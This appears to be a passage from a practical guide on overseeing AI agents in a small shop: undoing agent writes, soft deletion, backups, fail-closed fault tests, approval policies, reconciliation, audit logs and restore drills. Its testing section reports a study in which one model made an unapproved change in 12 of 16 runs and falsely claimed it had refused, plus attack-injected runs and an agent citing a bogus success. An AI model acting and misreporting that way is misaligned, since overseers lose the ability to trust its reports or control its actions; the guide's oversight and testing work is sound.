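### Restoring the agent doesn't restore the world

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints of the agent's conversation and progress so that a run can continue after a crash. Suppose the night agent saves a checkpoint at 02:03, refunds order 5498 at 02:04 and crashes at 02:05. When the framework restores the checkpoint, the customer still has the money, but the agent has no record of the refund and requests it again.

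The agent may also word the second request differently, which makes the repeat harder to recognise.

*ACRFence* (2026) describes a program between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. If only details such as the time have changed, the program returns the recorded answer without repeating the call. If the amount or recipient differs, it blocks the call until someone or something explicitly starts a new branch of the task. It also warns the agent about credentials that the earlier run used up.

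The comparison depends on a model's judgement. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes the evidence for the attack as a proof of concept and a survey of reported issues. The shop's refunds already have a simpler protection, because a restored agent can't change the server's idempotency key by rephrasing the request.

The log has to survive the crash too. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) tested a system that kept its recovery records in the same process as the agent, and the system lost every session in which the researchers caused a fault. The shop's server should therefore keep the log in its database, on a different machine from the agent.

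The shop can cause the same problem by restoring its own database. If it loads last night's backup at noon, every refund made since the backup looks unpaid, and confirmation tokens that clerks used that morning look unused. After such a restore, the owner should keep writes off, cancel all outstanding tokens, and compare the refund records with the payment company's before the next run starts.

### How often agent systems offer rollback

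*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Only 27 of them, about 6%, offered any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that only correct the agent's own memory and systems that compensate for part of a workflow. Even fewer can undo an effect outside the system, such as a payment, though the survey doesn't count these separately.

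The exact number of works that offer rollback is uncertain. In a check of 236 works, the two coders marked 19 between them as offering it but agreed on only 11. Even if the true total were three times as high, rollback would still be far less common than retrieval. The survey covers mostly research papers, so it doesn't measure how common rollback is in commercial products, and databases have offered it for decades.

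Ding and colleagues also found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after data was corrupted, or what resources it required. Cordon's rollback trials come close, but they cover only failed steps on one computer. *UndoBench* (October 2026) tests recovery separately from ordinary task completion, using 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios from eight business areas. An agent that completes a task when everything works may still be unable to recover when a connection drops halfway through. For now, an owner can't assume that an agent product includes a working undo, so the shop has to build one into its own server.

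### Soft deletion and how long to keep the data

With soft deletion, the server marks a record as deleted and hides it, and a separate job erases it later. If the agent deletes the wrong customer, a clerk can restore the record by removing the mark before that job runs. The clerk can also restore the linked addresses and order history if the server marked them instead of erasing them.

The record has to remain long enough for someone to notice the mistake. If there is a 10% chance each day that somebody notices a wrongly deleted customer, the share of mistakes still unnoticed after *n* days is 0.9ⁿ.

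| Time before erasure | Mistakes still unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 81% |
| 14 days | 23% |
| 30 days | 4% |
| 44 days | 1% |

The 10% is an assumption, but it shows why a 48-hour delay like Railway's works better for a live database than for a single customer record. People notice a missing database, but they may not look for a customer who orders once a year. For this shop, 45 days would be reasonable for customer records, and a week might be enough for exported reports.

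The server has to set the deletion date itself. If the agent could enter a date two months in the past, the erasure job would remove the record that night. The job should also have its own credential and erase nothing if far more records than usual are due for erasure.

Soft deletion can conflict with privacy law, because a hidden record still exists. In the European Union, a business normally has a month to respond when a customer asks it to erase her data, so the shop needs a way for a clerk to erase a record early. The erasure has to include copies too. Ding and colleagues point out that a deleted fact can survive in summaries and search indexes derived from it, which matters if the agent keeps notes about customers.

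### Backups outside the agent's reach

Soft deletion doesn't help if someone drops the whole table. To recover from that, the shop needs backups under a separate account, with a login that neither the agent nor the order server has. At PocketOS, the request that deleted the live data also made the backups disappear from the dashboard. The backup program should be able to add copies, but not delete them or shorten how long the shop keeps them.

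Restoring a full backup can also erase everyone's work since it was made. If the agent deleted one customer on Friday and the shop has taken 200 orders since, the owner should load Thursday's backup into a separate database and copy back only that customer's records. Loading it over the live database would erase the new orders. It's worth practising the separate restore every few months to find any data missing from the backups and learn how long it takes.

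### Saving the old state before each write

For smaller mistakes, the server can save the old value just before it makes a change. In a database, both actions can go in one transaction:

1. Copy the current record into a history table, with the run, the time and the write's number.
2. Make the change.
3. Commit both.

If the copy fails, perhaps because the disk is full, the transaction fails too and the record stays unchanged. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, the software likewise withheld the edit whenever it couldn't save the old version.

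The copy saved for undoing a write must include everything the write changes. If deleting a customer also deletes 11 orders, saving only the customer's row won't bring back the orders. For data in another company's system, the server has to read the old value first, then send the change on the condition that nobody has altered the value in between, for example with If-Match. If the other system doesn't support conditional writes, there is still a small risk of overwriting someone's edit.

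Refusing writes when the copy fails can stop the shop's work, so the server has to raise an alarm at once. Operations the owner has listed as exceptions, such as revoking a leaked key, should still go through when the history table is full.

Saving copies may do little to reduce the number of approval questions the owner has to ask. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs, only 15 of 59 file changes met their conditions for a private saved copy. Allowing those changes without approval cut the number of questions in harmless runs from 1,904 to 1,903. The other 14 questions it removed came from runs with an inserted attack, although the software still stopped all 29 actions that the researchers could link to an attack. The owner should save the old state so that she can repair mistakes, but still ask for approval of any write that follows untrusted text.

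## Testing the defaults and detecting unreported changes

A server that fails open during an outage can look strict until an outage happens, so its owner has to cause such faults deliberately before launch. After launch, she also needs a way to detect unreported changes, because her tests cover only the faults she thought of.

### Five faults to cause before launch

The tests should run on a copy of the shop, with the real server code, invented customers and the payment company's test account. The tester first sends a write with a valid grant and everything working, and confirms that it succeeds. Then she causes one fault and sends the same kind of write again. If she skips the first step, the server may refuse the write because she mistyped the customer number, not because of the fault.

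The tester should send test calls directly to the server rather than ask an agent to make them. An agent might not attempt a deletion, and then the server's check would never run.

| Fault | How to cause it | Correct result | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No configuration | Start the server without its list of grants, then with an empty list | Every write fails | The code reads an empty list as "no restrictions" |
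| No policy service | Stop it, then let it accept connections but never answer | Every write fails, apart from the named exceptions | A timeout lets the call through |
| Unlabelled tool | Add a harmless test write with no hint or grade | The call fails until a grant names the tool | An old grant with an asterisk covers it |
| Expired grant | Issue a one-minute grant and call before and after it ends | Only the first call succeeds | The server still holds a cached approval |
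| Unanswered confirmation | Ask for a deletion and ignore the question | The record is still there the next day | A timer approves pending requests |

The result of a test also depends on when the fault occurs. A server that contacts the policy service only at the start of a run will pass if the service is down from the beginning, but fail if the service goes down after the third refund. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) specifies each fault by where it occurs, what triggers it and what it does, so another tester can repeat it exactly.

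In some products, one setting determines whether requests are allowed when the authorization check can't run. Envoy, a network proxy, can ask a separate service whether to allow each request. If that service is unavailable, Envoy refuses requests unless failure_mode_allow is set to true, and the default is false, according to Envoy's *External Authorization*. Someone who sets it to true during an outage to get requests through again may well forget to change it back.

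*KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a gateway for companies' agents, reports two more tests worth copying. In one, 32 calls tried to use the same single-use permission at once, and the gateway let one through and refused 31. In the other, the target made the change but returned an error. The gateway recorded the outcome as unknown and refused a second attempt, even with a new request identifier. The owner can also test the shop's server by disconnecting the log. The server should then refuse ordinary writes, just as the design in *Bounded Agents* (2026) refuses an action when it can't reach the store that holds its evidence.

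### Checking the data as well as the reply

A call can return a refusal and still change something, so after each test the tester compares the whole database with a copy from before the call. She also checks the payment company's test account and the outgoing mail.

In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) compared databases before and after 2,128 agent runs in a simulated company. One task involved a change that needed a board's approval. Llama 3.3 70B made the change without approval in 12 of 16 runs and reported in all 12 that it had refused. A reviewer who read only the transcripts would have marked those 12 runs as safe. Most other models that broke the rule did so openly, so the false reports may be limited to one model family.

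A call can also return a success response without making the requested change. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent to turn off an automatic email reply. The agent sent the text "False" instead of the Boolean value false, and the system treated any non-empty text as true. The automatic reply stayed on, but the call returned no error, and the agent quoted the returned value as proof of success.

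Checking only the field named in the task misses changes elsewhere. In Khurdi's approval task, the simulator's own checks covered two fields. Of 58 harmful runs, 21 changed something else, such as a description or a work note, and the simulator scored all 21 as successes.

Some effects also arrive late, such as an email that a queue sends ten minutes after the call. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses read-only checks that can return true, false or unknown. The tester should repeat a check that returns unknown, and count the trial as a failure if the result stays unknown.

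### How many trials are enough

Suppose the tester runs 300 trials and finds no unauthorised write. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or just under 5%. She can therefore put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For *n* clean trials the limit is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the underlying bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's work of 1983 and gives 299 as the exact number of trials needed.

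| Clean trials | The rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The result applies only to the faults she tried. If she splits the 300 trials equally among the five faults, each gets 60, and the limit for any one of them is 4.9%. To lower the limit to 1% for each fault, she needs 1,500 trials, which a program can run overnight.

The trials also have to be roughly independent and resemble real use, as Kaur stresses. Sending the same call 300 times to code that always behaves the same way amounts to one test. The tester should vary the tool, the arguments, when the fault begins and the number of simultaneous calls.

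Even a 1% chance of an unauthorised write may be too high. If the policy service fails during a batch of 20 refunds and each has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one unauthorised payment is about 18%. If a trial produces an unauthorised write, the tester should find the bug and restart the count, because reporting 1 failure in 300 as a low rate would leave a known flaw in the server.

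Another reason to repeat tests with a real agent is that harmful behavior may not appear on every run. No combination of model and task in Khurdi's study caused damage every time. For the 13 harmful combinations in the development set, an average of 80% of runs caused no damage. For five harmful combinations from models kept aside for the final test, the average was 57.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, a tester needs about 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once. Khurdi designed the tasks to make damage fairly common, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, but they are a good reason not to approve an agent after one clean demonstration.

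### Estimating prompts from recorded runs

A policy that passes every fault test may still prompt the clerk too often. The owner can estimate how often by replaying calls from past runs through the proposed rules, without executing them, and counting the resulting prompts.

Waghmare and Sufi did this with 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two public test suites. Of these, 1,209 were harmless and 949 contained an inserted attack. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the responsible call in 29 of them.

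| Policy | Approval points in harmless runs | Attack actions stopped for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity calls | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Ask about every write | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Session guard | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |
| Session guard, with web visits as ordinary reads | 1,891 | 18 of 29 |

The session guard, which asks before a call that could leak what the agent has already read, stopped 11 more attack actions and asked nine more questions. That seems to be an excellent tradeoff, but the last row shows that all 11 depend on how the guard treats web page fetches. A plain read/write rule lets an agent fetch any page because fetching changes nothing, while the guard treats a fetch as a possible leak through the address.

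All 11 also came from the test suite's Slack tasks, where an agent reads messages and visits web pages. In harmless runs, the guard asked 13 more questions than the read/write rule did on Slack tasks and four fewer on office tasks. The two policies asked equally often in the other five domains. An owner whose agents never fetch web pages would probably benefit little from this part of the guard.

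The guard generated about 1.6 questions per harmless run. A shop with 30 such runs would get about 47 questions a day, close to the number at which Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands. Replaying the shop's own runs would give a better estimate, because those test suites don't have its mix of refunds and address changes.

A replay can't show what would have happened after a question, because the recorded agent was never interrupted. A real agent might stop or try another route. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) therefore compares policies only on identical requests and excludes whatever the agent does after a refusal. A question also doesn't prevent harm if the person says yes. In the user study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had written their own rules approved 133 of the 199 prompts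 about actions that went too far. The 29 of 29 figure therefore counts opportunities to stop an attack.

The owner can also try a policy on live calls without enforcing it. OPA, an open-source policy engine, has a dry-run setting that allows every request and logs what the policy would have decided. If someone leaves it on after the trial, the server fails open, but its log still records refusals, so the policy appears to be enforced. Repeating the first fault test with a harmless write on the live configuration would catch this.

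### Matching every change to a grant

Reconciliation means comparing two independent records of the same events. Every morning, the shop takes the database's own list of changes and matches each one to a grant and a run in the server's log, and any change without a match needs an explanation.

In PostgreSQL, the list of changes can come from the recovery log or from a trigger, which is code that the database runs whenever a table changes. The log can supply every changed row but not the account that made the change. A trigger can also record the account, but the table's owner can disable it. The agent should not have access to either source.

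Suppose the database lists 412 row changes for one day.

| Made by | Row changes | Matched to |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 268 | A login session |
| Day agent | 90 | A grant or confirmation, and a run |
| Night agent | 24 | Eight refunds under that night's grant, three rows each |
| Erasure job | 28 | Its standing grant |
| Unexplained | 2 | |

One of the two remaining changes is a new row in the notifications table, created at the same moment as an address change. A developer added a trigger last week that creates such rows, so the owner checks that the notification is harmless and adds it to the list of the tool's effects. The other is an address change at 03:17, made with the order server's database account but absent from the server's log. Either the server has a route that skips logging, or another program has the account's password. The owner should change the password and suspend unattended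 writes until she knows which. The number of remaining changes, here two out of 412, has no bearing on how serious they are.

The comparison should also run from log entries to rows, because an entry with no matching row means the server reported a change that didn't happen. It should check values too, since matching by time and table alone would have missed the agent that stored the text "False".

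An agent can also act outside the database, so the shop needs the payment company's statement to check refunds and the mail provider's list of sent messages to check emails. A change log doesn't record reads, so reconciliation can't detect an agent that copied customer data without altering it.

Daily reconciliation can also find a mistake up to a day late. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, software that makes a similar comparison before the database commits. It holds the transaction open, lists every change, including those made by triggers, and compares the list with what the application approved. If the two differ, or if it can't establish that the list is complete, it rolls the transaction back. In tests on three database tasks, the researchers left the agent's command unchanged but altered its result with hidden triggers. Rules that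 examined only the command let all 27 wrong results through, while EffectMatch stopped them all.

The researchers chose those faults, and someone still has to specify the correct result for each kind of write. Zhang and colleagues insist that the agent can't do this, because it would be checking itself. The specification for the shop's refunds is short and covers three rows in three known tables. The check also adds little time. In one PostgreSQL test, verifying that no change could be made by another route raised the median time from about 13 to 29 milliseconds. The shop could use such a check for deletions and refunds and leave address changes to the morning comparison.

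### What each log entry needs

Missing fields can make both replay and reconciliation impossible. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tried to check 1,545 recorded runs against rules that depend on approval, but couldn't evaluate those rules on any run because none contained an approval identifier. It proposes a minimum of twelve fields per event, and the shop's list includes similar fields.

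| Field | What it lets the owner find out |
|---|---|
| Time and write number | Which row changes belong to this call |
| Run, with its scheduled time | Which job made the change, even if it started late |
| Caller's credential and responsible person | Whether the agent or the clerk acted |
| Tool, version and arguments | Exactly what the caller asked for |
| Target and recipient | Whose record changed, or who received something |
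| Grant and confirmation identifiers | Who allowed it |
| Idempotency key | Whether two requests were one write |
| State before and after | What changed and how to restore it |
| Sources the agent had read | Whether untrusted text came first |
| Outcome and reason | Whether the write succeeded, failed or remains unknown |

The log should include refused calls, since repeated attempts at a blocked deletion are a useful warning. It should leave out passwords and keys, and it can point to the history table instead of copying customers' addresses.

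Cloudflare's WriteGuard sends its entries in the background so that the agent doesn't have to wait, but an entry sent this way may not arrive. Roe-Meschke and Johnson say the company is still working out what delivery guarantees customers need. The shop can avoid losing entries about changes to its own data by saving each entry in the same transaction as the change. For a refund, the server should save an entry before contacting the payment company and add the outcome afterwards.

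Each log entry can include a digest of the previous one, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain and reveals the tampering. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an overhead of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so the shop's 1,000 monthly writes would add roughly half a megabyte. The owner should store the latest digest on another system, because someone could otherwise cut off the end of the log or rebuild the whole chain without being detected.

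### When to test again

A passed test applies to the system as it was that day.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new tool | Its grade, the five fault tests, and the search for other routes to the same write |
| A tool's description or arguments | Its grade and the runs with a real agent |
| The model | The runs with a real agent, and a replay of new recordings |
| The schedule | The tests of expiry, overlapping runs and missed runs |
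| A permission, trigger or server version | The fault tests and one reconciliation on the test copy |

The model uses tool descriptions to choose tools, so a changed description matters even when the code behind the tool stays the same. The owner can save a digest of the tool list and have the server block a changed tool until someone has read the new version.

A new tool can let an agent bypass the server even if the server itself hasn't changed. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that comes with a scan that fails if an agent also has built-in shell, file or web tools that overlap with the gateway's. Running such a scan whenever the agent's configuration changes takes little effort.

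A new model doesn't change the results of tests that send calls straight to the server, but it can change which calls the agent attempts. In Khurdi's study, the number of tasks with damage ranged from seven of 20 for the smallest model to one of 20 for each of the four most capable. The models differed in training as well as ability, so an upgrade doesn't guarantee less damage.

Permissions can also change even if the tools stay the same. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a database account gained the right to create temporary tables after the initial check. The list of protected tables looked the same, and only a fresh check of the account's rights detected the change.

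### A timed restore drill

The owner should time the regular restore drills and hold the first one before launch. One person damages a copy of the shop, and another, preferably someone who didn't write the instructions, repairs it.

1. The first person deletes a customer with 11 orders, then adds a new order for a different customer.
2. She sends the usual alert, and the clock starts.
3. The second person finds the backup, loads it into a separate database and copies back the missing records.
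4. Both check that the customer and all 11 orders have returned and that the new order is still there.
5. They write down how long each step took and how old the newest recovered data was.

The new order is in the drill to catch a restoration that erases later work, as some did in Waghmare and Sufi's tests.

Measuring recovery time from the alert includes delays that the restore command's run time leaves out. Suppose it takes 25 minutes to reach the person with the backup login, 40 to load the data and 15 to copy and check the records. Those 80 minutes fit between an alert at 06:30 and opening time at 09:00. But if the only person with the login is on a flight, the shop opens without its data, so a second person needs access.

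### Acceptance table

The owner can use this table to decide whether the interface is ready, and to judge later whether it still is.

| Requirement | Evidence | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| The list includes every write | The list matches what the server offers to the most powerful credential, including old API versions | Someone finds a working call that isn't on the list |
| Writes start switched off | Without configuration, every write fails and the data stays the same | Any write succeeds without a grant |
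| Checks fail closed | 300 varied trials of each fault, with no unauthorised write | One unauthorised write, or a dry-run setting left on |
| Grants hold their limits | The server refuses a 21st refund, a late call and all but one of several simultaneous calls for the same refund | The night's total exceeds the cap |
| A person confirms deletions | An ignored question leaves the record in place, and the agent's account can't open the approval page | A deletion has no clerk's login behind it |
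| The agent has no other route | Attempts from the agent's account to reach the database and the payment company fail | A change has no entry in the server's log |
| Retries don't repeat a write | A refund with a lost reply produces one payment | The payment company's statement shows two |
| The clerk can keep up with the questions | A replay of the shop's own runs gives two or three a day | She gets dozens a day, or approves them within a second or two |
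| Every change has an explanation | The daily reconciliation leaves nothing open | A remainder stays open overnight, or the comparison didn't run |
| Missed runs raise an alarm | Stopping the scheduler in a test produces an alert by 06:30 | The owner hears about it from a customer |
| Lost data can come back | A timed drill finishes before opening time and keeps later orders | The drill overruns, erases newer work or is months overdue |
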